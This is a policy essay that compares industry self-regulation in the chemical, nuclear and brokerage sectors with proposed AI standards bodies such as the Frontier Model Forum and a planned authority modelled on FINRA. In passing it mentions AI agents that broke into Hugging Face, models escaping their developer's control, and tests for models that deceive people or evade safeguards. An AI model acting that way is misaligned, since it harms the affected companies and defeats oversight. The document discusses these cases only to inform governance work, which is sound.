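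The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects its members' plants itself rather than relying on their own reports. About every two years it sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. The team, which includes experienced staff from other companies' plants, watches operators at work, examines equipment and asks about past mistakes. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It does not publish the ratings, but at a private annual meeting the chief executives learn how one another's plants have done, and any whose plant has done badly must face the people whose business it endangers.

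A bad rating can also cost a company money. Nuclear companies insure their plants against damage through a mutual insurer that they own, so they pay for one another's accidents. The insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and considers their ratings when it sets premiums. One expert in the survey *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* proposed a similar arrangement for AI developers.

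The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a government agency that Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", inspects plants itself and can close them. By the time King and Lenox wrote, INPO had twice chosen to share its assessment of a member with the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) criticised the management of Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, for years without much result. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then sent the owner a scathing letter about its managers, and the owner's two top executives left in 1988. Private criticism from fellow nuclear companies seems to have carried much more weight once the NRC had closed the plant and it was losing money.

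American reactors ran better after 1979. In 1980 the average reactor shut itself down unexpectedly about seven times a year, and by the early 1990s fewer than two. Average output rose from 56% of capacity in 1980 to 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000. No American power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island.

It is harder to say how much of this INPO achieved. Every company joined at about the same time, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger give this as a reason for studying the chemical industry instead. The NRC's tighter rules after Three Mile Island, operators' growing experience and the extra money earned by keeping a reactor running could also have contributed. Rees gives a useful, detailed account of how companies responded to INPO's pressure, but it can't show what they would have done without it. INPO has also missed things. In 2002 workers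 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had built up over several years without INPO's inspectors or the government's catching it.

The evidence on the disappointing programme comes from a better-designed study, while the evidence for the successful one is mostly a plausible historical account. Comparing them is still worthwhile, but the comparison can only be rough.

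### What separated the two programmes

The two bodies differed most in monitoring. Responsible Care asked a chief executive to sign a form, while INPO sent people to inspect its members' plants. A company that wanted the reputation without the expense of complying could therefore get it much more easily from Responsible Care.

Responsible Care and INPO also differed in how they penalized members that performed badly. Responsible Care's only formal penalty was expulsion, which is hard to use because the trade association loses a paying member and the bad company escapes even mild pressure. INPO had smaller penalties it could use more often, such as a poor rating in front of other executives or a higher insurance bill, and it could leave the largest penalty to the NRC. Chemical companies also had a government regulator, the Environmental Protection Agency, but Responsible Care did not rely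 on it to discipline members that ignored the codes.

Shared reputation probably does not explain the difference, because both industries had it, but it does help explain why the bodies existed. Nash studied the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that they arose only in industries the public distrusted or thought unsafe. But a company can want its industry to look safe and still hope that other companies will pay for it. King and Lenox add that a trade association worried about reputation can try to change public opinion instead of reducing pollution.

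From this comparison, King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders". They must be outsiders so that they judge fairly and don't use penalties against a competitor, and informed enough to tell a good plant from a bad one. A government agency, an independent certifier, or even journalists with the data could do this.

Two cases are too few to tell which of these conditions matters most, or whether a body needs all of them. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies and much less competition, either of which would have made cooperation easier.

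### How AI companies have kept their promises

No study of AI matches the chemical ones. Researchers have instead taken the companies' public promises and looked for evidence that they kept them.

The most thorough check of voluntary promises covers those that leading AI developers made at the White House in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company tests its models with outside experts, and applies them to what 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

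The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, came last with 13%. The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

Forum members received credit in the study for belonging to the Forum, but this explains little of the gap between their scores and other companies'. Two indicators concern sharing information with other companies and belonging to a body that shares information about risks. All six members satisfied both, and few other companies did. Without those two indicators, the gap shrinks from about 34 percentage points to about 30.

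Selection is a bigger problem. Responsible Care attracted dirtier chemical companies, whereas the Forum admits only companies that can show a record of work on safety. Its members are also large or well-funded frontier developers with staff to write safety reports, and all six were among the first seven companies to sign the commitments. The seventh, Inflection, never joined the Forum and scored 37%, but this is weak evidence in the Forum's favour because Microsoft hired away most of Inflection's staff in March 2024. The scores cannot show whether the Forum made its members more careful, because Wang and colleagues measured each company only once.

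The scores also measured disclosure rather than conduct. A company got no credit for undisclosed precautions, although it had promised to publish only some of what it did. This matters most for the security of model weights, where at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero. A company with excellent security might sensibly say little about it. (The paper gives the average for this commitment as both 17% and 23%, apparently because Palantir has zero in the text and full marks in the table of scores.) The marking was generous elsewhere. Companies that don't make images or audio got full marks for labelling them, and every company got credit for joining an information-sharing forum because all 16 belonged to a consortium run by a government institute.

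Even so, no company had published evidence that it kept all the promises, and Wang and colleagues found some promises too vague to judge. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. The commitments had no system for checking on the companies, so outsiders had to decide what counted as keeping a promise.

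Companies made more specific promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen, including xAI and China's Zhipu, agreed to publish frameworks defining the level of risk they would consider intolerable, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. They promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The frameworks were due by a summit in France in early 2025.

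Twelve companies had published a framework by late 2025. Some of them were not among the original 16 that made the promise in Seoul, so several of those 16 had evidently not kept it. Stelling and colleagues graded the twelve frameworks that December against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best parts of all twelve would have reached 52%, which suggests that companies could improve a good deal by learning from one another, as the Forum wants them to. Hardly any of the companies stated in numbers how much risk they would accept or at what point they would stop development.

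The usefulness of these scores depends on how well the standards of older industries fit AI, and some of the criteria may be premature because nobody can yet measure AI's risks well. The scores also cover only what companies wrote. A company could publish an excellent framework and ignore it, or take more care than its framework requires. Outsiders have almost no way to check a company's promise not to deploy an intolerably dangerous model, because the company sets the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether its safeguards are good enough.

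The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers more of what companies do. For the December 2025 edition, the institute gathered evidence on 35 indicators from public documents and a survey of the companies, and a panel of independent experts used it to grade them. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers got grades in the D range. No company scored above a D on plans for controlling AI more capable than people.

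Expert graders can notice things that a checklist misses, but another panel might have graded differently. The institute also campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and not every company answered its survey. The index covers only four of the Forum's six members, leaving out Amazon and Microsoft. Three of the four ranked highest, but Meta did no better than xAI, which has never belonged to the Forum. If membership raised standards by much, Meta would probably have done better than xAI, though a comparison of two companies is weak evidence.

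### The newest promises

The Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles III presented on 4 December 2026, will be harder to assess than any of these. They state that AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and that people should stay responsible when the stakes are highest. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) says the principles do not aim to prescribe a system of regulation, and it mentions no inspections, reports or penalties.

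Accounts differ on who has promised to follow the principles. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories, but Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that no company has formally signed. According to Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026), the strictest passage, on biological weapons, AI that copies itself and attacks on critical systems, leaves the limits to a future international agreement. The principles contain less to constrain companies than Responsible Care did in 1990, but they may still help if they make such an agreement easier to reach.

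The White House's September Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities now has deadlines. LaCasse reports that developers are to set up safety teams and arrange outside evaluation by 31 December 2026, and to have internal controls and independent compliance committees by 31 January 2027. Nobody has said what will happen to a company that misses these deadlines. But outsiders can at least check whether companies have met them, and a company that has no compliance committee in February will find that hard to justify.

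### How the two AI consortia compare

The table compares the Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum with the two older bodies. The column for Responsible Care describes the programme as it was in the 1990s, before it required outside certification.

| | Responsible Care | INPO | Partnership on AI | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Monitoring** | Yearly self-assessment | Regular inspections | Companies' own case studies; one staff review of public documents | None made public |
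| **Sanctions** | Expulsion, never used | Ratings, insurance costs, referral to the regulator | None for ignoring guidance | None made public |
| **Shared reputation** | Strong | Very strong | Weak | Partial |
| **Regulator able to step in** | Yes, but not tied to the programme | Yes, and closely tied | None tied to it | None tied to it |

Both AI bodies ask less of their members than Responsible Care did. To belong, a chemical company had to adopt the codes and report its progress every year. Neither AI body is known to require anything similar.

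The Forum and INPO are both secretive. INPO keeps its ratings from the public, but other nuclear companies, the insurer and, if necessary, the regulator can find out how a plant is doing. As far as outsiders can tell, a Forum member learns about a rival's failures only if the rival chooses to report them.

### Whether AI is too different

These comparisons may be unfair, because the older industries had reasons to cooperate that AI companies lack. Customers could not tell one company's chlorine from another's, but they can distinguish ChatGPT from Claude. American nuclear plants also answered to a single regulator, while frontier developers work in several countries under different laws.

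The point about reputation is partly right, since a company with its own good reputation has less reason to rescue a careless rival's. But sharing a reputation did not make chemical companies keep their promises, so AI companies may not lose much by having separate ones. A separate reputation can even help by rewarding a company for being safer than the others, but only if outsiders can see the difference, which again requires monitoring. AI companies' reputations are also partly shared. The attack on Hugging Face was OpenAI's failure, but Amodei used it to argue for slowing the whole field.

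The lack of a single regulator is less of a problem for the Forum because all six members are American. The US government could, if it chose, do for them roughly what the NRC does for nuclear plants. Other governments are considering a larger role. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the British prime minister calls for independent experts to check how developers manage risks and offers to have the government's AI Security Institute evaluate their models. Developers can refuse the offer, so it does not yet carry the threat of government enforcement.

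Chinese developers are a harder case, because no regulator covers both them and the Americans. The nuclear industry faced the same difficulty after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Three years later, operators from around the world set up the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which sends teams to inspect members' plants although no international regulator backs it. Inspection across borders is evidently possible without a common regulator, but it did not prevent the 2011 disaster at the Fukushima plant in Japan, whose owner was a member. Three of the plant's reactors melted down after a tsunami came over a sea wall that was too low.

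Competition is a more serious difference between the nuclear and AI industries than reputation or regulation. In the 1980s most American nuclear companies had local monopolies, and state officials set their prices. An engineer could tell another company about a faulty valve without losing a customer, and could inspect its plant for two weeks without learning anything his own employer could use against it. A Google engineer who spent two weeks inside OpenAI would learn a great deal that Google could use, so AI companies could not simply copy INPO's peer inspections. They would need inspectors who do not work for a competitor, such as METR's researchers, and who have a right to enter without an invitation.

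## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an organisation that would certify independent auditors of AI companies and might also test models itself. Its working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. The companies took the idea from FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers, but their plan leaves out government supervision. Most of FINRA's power over its members depends on that supervision and the law behind it.

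### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees, and most brokers must join. It writes and enforces rules, monitors daily trading for manipulation, licenses people who work in the industry and settles disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026).

FINRA drafts its own rules, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) generally has to approve them before they take effect. An approved rule has the force of law for every member. The SEC can also rewrite or delete a rule, though it rarely does, according to Thomas's Lawfare article *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026).

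Suppose a firm's brokers keep trading in a retired customer's account just to earn commissions. FINRA's examiners might discover this on a routine visit, or the customer might complain. If the firm accepts the finding, it usually settles and pays a fine. Otherwise it gets a hearing, and can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. In the worst cases FINRA can expel the firm, which then generally has to stop dealing with the public.

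FINRA uses AI to search trading records for signs of fraud, check the advertising videos on firms' websites and summarise thousands of complaints, according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*.

FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, and a public governor can't have a significant business relationship with a member. FINRA has still made mistakes. Its own review in 2009 found that its examiners had missed chances to catch Allen Stanford, who had cheated investors out of about $7 billion.

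### Hassabis's proposal

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most powerful models. The company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without an established procedure. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, at first limited GPT-5.6 to customers the government had vetted. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told Axios the episode was "a bit of a wake-up call" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*).

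Hassabis published his alternative, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July. He proposes an American standards body modelled on FINRA, with federal oversight and funded mostly by the industry. The body would choose benchmarks and decide how well a model must do on them to count as "Frontier-class". Developers of such models would at first share them voluntarily, up to 30 days before release.

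The body would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories to test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It might also look for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The rule could apply to foreign models and to models that anyone can download, but weaker models would be exempt.

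Developers would help write the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Hassabis suggests revising the tests about every three months at first. He also wants the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown if the danger becomes serious enough.

The essay leaves some important details open. "Up to 30 days" sets no minimum, so a developer could hand over a model two days before release and still be taking part. Hassabis does not say who would decide that the tests were good enough to become compulsory. He writes that the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI but does not promise an independent majority, though he told Axios that he had one in mind.

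The largest gap is probably the timing of the review. A review before release would not have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible. Thomas's version of the plan would extend testing to models that developers use only internally and let inspectors look at how a company trains and monitors its models.

### Who could stop a release

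All three companies published frameworks for federal regulation in June. Google's used the FINRA structure, and OpenAI's would build on the expertise of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office. The chief executives also gave their own views, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared in July. All of them wanted outsiders to test frontier models before public release, but they disagreed about who should make the final decision.

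Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block a release from the day the agency opened. Sam Altman of OpenAI preferred the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world, as a model. The table also lists two later proposals from Anthropic.

| Proposal | Who would judge the model | How someone could stop it |
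|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, July | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | Once tests were compulsory, a model that failed could not be deployed in the US |
| Altman, by July | An American-led international forum | The forum could withhold certification, which would restrict access to frontier models and markets |
| Anthropic's draft bill, by November | Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | The department could ask a federal judge to halt the model |
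| Amodei, 30 November | Government agencies or licensed outside organisations | A regulator could block release, and also training or use inside the company |

Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the comparison with aviation suggests. An aircraft maker has to satisfy the regulator before an airliner can carry passengers. To suspend a model under the bill, the government would have to persuade a judge that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of doing more than $1 billion of damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model.

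Some of the bill's features would be hard for a voluntary body to copy. For instance, evaluators would have to report an imminent risk from one of those three sources to the department within 72 hours, even if the developer didn't want them to.

Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that by the end of November Amodei wanted regulators to be able to stop training or internal use when they judged the risk unacceptable. This went further than the early draft that Anthropic had shared privately with members of Congress. The company may have changed its mind, or it may have asked Congress only for what it thought could pass.

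Altman's comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency is also weak in one respect. The agency can inspect a country's nuclear sites and report violations to the United Nations Security Council, but it can't force anyone to close a reactor. Altman's forum would have more leverage if its members controlled the best models and the largest markets, but it would still need governments to keep uncertified companies out.

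### The plan for a body without government oversight

For a while the government seemed ready to provide the oversight. Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan for an independent regulator of frontier AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, under which the regulator would have reported to the SEC. The administration wanted the regulator to vet models with the industry's input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

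The plan then stalled. Officials had drafted an executive order, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new regulation, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of an article in The Information. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on industry standards before the government did anything more.

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were discussing a standards body before Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September. By late September they had a working group and a list of tasks. The authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and certify auditors. It would also spell out what companies must do to meet their existing commitments.

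The last of these tasks may be the most useful. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the companies' safety frameworks had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. A common standard could at least require every company to include all three.

The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. CAISI already does some of this testing. The Next Web reported that by the middle of the year five developers were giving the Commerce Department access to models before release, but that the arrangement was voluntary and CAISI had no statutory authority and fewer than 200 staff. Some members of the working group doubted that CAISI could keep up and wanted to add their own tests. Nobody had settled how the two organisations would divide the work.

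The candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser came from varied backgrounds:

- Sriram Krishnan advised the Trump administration on AI policy.
- Arati Prabhakar ran the White House science office under Biden.
- Condoleezza Rice is a former secretary of state.
- David Friedberg is an entrepreneur and investor.
- Beth Barnes founded METR.
- Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI.

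Barnes and Christiano were possible scientific advisers. Accounts differ on how far the search had gone. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) says the companies had approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive and had contacted Prabhakar. 李 reports the companies had not yet formally approached some of the people on the list.

The authority does not appear to have launched by early December. A few news aggregators have reported a formal launch, but better sources have not confirmed it. In a statement on 15 September, OpenAI confirmed only that work was under way, The Straits Times reported. The Information reported that the companies hoped to open it by the end of the year or early in 2027, so it is not late yet.

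A White House statement on 3 December also suggests that the authority was not yet operating. According to TNOnline's *EUA*, the six companies that signed the White House accord in September, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to coordinate their work under the accord through the Frontier Model Forum. They also stressed the need for standards for auditing their internal safeguards. The three companies had planned to make setting such standards one of the new authority's jobs.

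Under the accord, each company is to hire an outside auditor by 31 December, probably before anyone has certified an auditor or agreed on what an audit should cover. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A new authority might therefore spend its first months trying to standardise audits that have already begun.

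### What the authority would lack

Much about the authority is undecided, but the absence of a government supervisor already separates it from FINRA in several ways.

| | FINRA | Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as planned |
|---|---|---|
| **Membership** | Compulsory for most firms that deal with the public | Terms undecided; no law requires it |
| **Rules** | Bind all members once the SEC approves them | Bind only companies that agree to them |
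| **Checks** | FINRA's own examiners | Certified outside auditors; its own tests undecided |
| **Heaviest penalty** | Expulsion, which generally ends a firm's business with the public | None announced |
| **Supervisor** | The SEC | None |

The authority could write fines into a membership contract, and a court would presumably enforce it. But a company that can resign will not accept a fine larger than what it would lose by leaving. In the invented payoffs from the earlier discussion of cooperation, a company gets 6 if it and its rival are both careful, and 8 if it cuts corners while the rival is careful. A fine of 3 would reduce the 8 to 5, so the company would do better to stay careful. But if it would lose only 1 by resigning, it can leave, cut corners and keep 7, however large the fine.

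A broker generally can't leave FINRA without giving up the business, but an AI company that left the new authority could keep selling the same models to the same customers. It would lose a mark of approval and perhaps some goodwill, which might matter to a bank choosing a supplier but probably not to most people who use a chatbot.

Other organisations could discourage developers from leaving. Insurers could charge uncertified companies more, and large customers could refuse to buy from them. Thomas suggests that the federal government, itself a large customer, could favour developers that follow standards approved by CAISI. That would restore modest supervision without a new law, although a developer that sold little to the government could still ignore the standards.

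A supervisor also keeps a self-regulatory organisation from doing too little. Thomas expects such an organisation, without supervision, to write one acceptable set of rules and then stop, since every new rule costs its members money. He would let the supervising agency request a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the response was inadequate. The companies would then have a reason to write a good rule first. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission put similar pressure on the nuclear industry's institute.

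Enforcement has the same problem. In Thomas's design, the industry body would handle ordinary examinations and lighter penalties, such as extra tests for a borderline model. The supervising agency would keep the power to suspend a model after release or impose a large fine. Without an agency, the companies would have to give a private organisation these powers over themselves, and they could later take them back.

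Congress could also give a supervised body the protection from competition law that the companies have asked for. SAFA would start without that protection, while its founders are defending a lawsuit over their calls for a slowdown.

Independence from the government has some advantages. The companies can start without waiting for Congress, and the summer's export controls showed how abruptly an administration can act. Thomas also argues that any supervising agency is open to political control because the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies, a power the courts recently upheld. He relies on a non-profit board, whose members the president could not remove, for independence. But he wants the board and the agency to check each other, and the current plan has only the board.

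The government could still step in later. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the September accord refers to possible future "laws or regulations". A credible threat of legislation might make companies take a private body more seriously, but they could also cite the body as proof that legislation was unnecessary. According to 李, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create new organisations to answer public worry without solving the underlying problem.

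### Meta's refusal

Meta opposes a common authority, public or private. According to ETV Bharat, Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and argued that each company should be responsible for making its own products safe. The authority was not expected to include Meta's models in its first assessments, though that could change if they became capable enough.

Zuckerberg's position has some merit. Nobody yet knows the best way to test a frontier model, and if every company used the same test, they would all miss the same dangers. Companies that work separately may find different problems. A single body run by a few rivals might also acquire a good deal of power over everyone else.

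But separate responsibility works best when a company pays for the damage it causes, and Meta might be unable to pay for the damage from a catastrophe. The companies could also keep different tests while agreeing on a minimum standard, so the argument for variety does not rule out a common authority.

Meta is willing to make some promises, but it seems to object mainly to letting an organisation it does not control choose its auditor or set its internal standards. It belongs to the Frontier Model Forum and signed the September accord, under which it does both itself. Zuckerberg said at the White House that companies had agreed to several layers of auditing and controls, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that Meta joined the other signatories on 3 December in agreeing to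 the deadlines.

Meta's absence would also make it harder to keep the other companies in SAFA. A member that delayed a model after a bad test could lose customers to Meta, which would have made no promise to wait. The founders might then want a weaker standard or stop enforcing the one they had. The second stage of Hassabis's plan deals with this by making the tests compulsory for everyone who sells a frontier model in the United States, but SAFA could not impose that requirement itself.

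### The charge that the largest companies would write the rules

The three founders already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, but a start-up may have none of these. Critics therefore fear that rules meant to make AI safer would mostly protect the companies that helped to write them. Some people in the industry share this worry about SAFA, especially about its effect on developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

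Hassabis would exempt all models below the frontier, which should exempt nearly every start-up. Thomas proposes that the rules cover any company with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. He argues that taking part would cost very little compared with computing on that scale.

A rough calculation supports him. Suppose a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Reaching the threshold would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. Even a $2 million certification fee would add less than 2%. But a delay could cost a new company much more than the fee, because the company may be running out of money while it waits for a result.

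How well the exemption works depends on who sets the threshold. Established companies could lower it when smaller rivals start to worry them, so Thomas would leave it to the supervising agency, which could take the industry's advice. SAFA has no such agency, and its founders plan to let SAFA itself decide which models need assessment. The exemption is the best reply to the charge of entrenchment, but it needs a supervising agency, which is the part of the FINRA model that the companies have dropped.

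Thomas also suggests rules for the board, most of which a private body could adopt. Independent members should outnumber industry members by two or three. Developers should jointly elect the industry members, because a permanent seat for each founder would let each one push for rules that mainly hurt its rivals. A new independent member would need the support of a majority of the industry members and a majority of the existing independents. This should keep out people either side considers hostile, though it might also keep out some of the industry's more useful critics.

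Open-weight developers have the stronger complaint. If the standard required developers to monitor customers and cut off those who misuse a model, no open-weight model could pass, however carefully its developer had tested it. Hassabis would give open-source representatives seats on the board. Thomas would leave open-weight models to the supervising agency, and the companies deploying them would have no part in the industry body.

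Under Thomas's plan, an American company could deploy an open-weight model only if the model was on a register of approved models. The public would pay for the initial tests, so small companies would not have to. The company would also have to declare, under penalty, that it had not weakened the model's safeguards. Thomas has a reason to put the duty on the deploying company, since a foreign developer that gives its weights away has little incentive to comply. But open-weight models are often the cheap alternative to models from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, and the register would give customers another reason to buy from those three.

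None of this would shut anyone out of the market as long as certification is voluntary, because a start-up could ignore SAFA as easily as Meta could. The danger to smaller developers would grow if governments, insurers or cloud companies began to require certification. Those requirements would also make expulsion a more serious penalty, so the founders can't easily give SAFA the power to restrain Meta without also enabling it to exclude start-ups.

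### Who should pay for the standards

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, three former officials and policy specialists, think industry funding is as much a danger as the board. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, they compare an industry-funded AI evaluator with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid those agencies to rate the banks' own securities and could switch agencies if they disliked a rating.

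A single standards body would not face quite the same pressure, since companies would have no rival body to turn to. But auditors would face it if SAFA only certified them and let each company choose its own, because a strict auditor might lose clients to a lenient one. SAFA could reduce the problem by assigning auditors to companies or by paying the auditors from a common fund.

Nguyen and colleagues propose dividing the work instead. Only funders outside the industry would pay for deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean. AI companies could fund shared testing equipment, perhaps through MLCommons. Institutions with a record of public service, such as the research organisation RAND and the civil liberties group the Center for Democracy & Technology, would run the evaluations.

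Thomas is more willing to use industry money. He estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, so 50 would cost $50 million. That is nearly 17 times what the Frontier Model Forum received in its 2025 financial year. He would fund this through a charge on companies that supply computing power, and they would pass the cost on to everyone who uses it. No single developer could then threaten to withhold a large share of the budget. However, the charge would need a law, and a private authority would have to rely on fees or donations.

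Nguyen and colleagues probably have the safer principle, but they do not say who would provide enough neutral money. Writing standards should cost less than testing models, so foundations might be able to fund it. Nguyen and colleagues' more urgent recommendation may be that companies commit money and access together for several years, including access to unreleased models, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either after a bad result. Evaluators now usually see only what a company chooses to show them, one release at a time and under a confidentiality agreement.

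They also warn against treating a test as proof that a model is safe. Tests of frontier models are still unreliable, and a developer may change a model after it passes. They recommend certifying how a company tests and monitors its models over time, and stating clearly that early results are provisional. They would also reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups, because people in Brussels or Seoul may see little reason to trust a certificate from an American body that American companies fund. Thomas would give foreign companies no vote, partly because their staff could not get the security clearances needed for the most sensitive tests.
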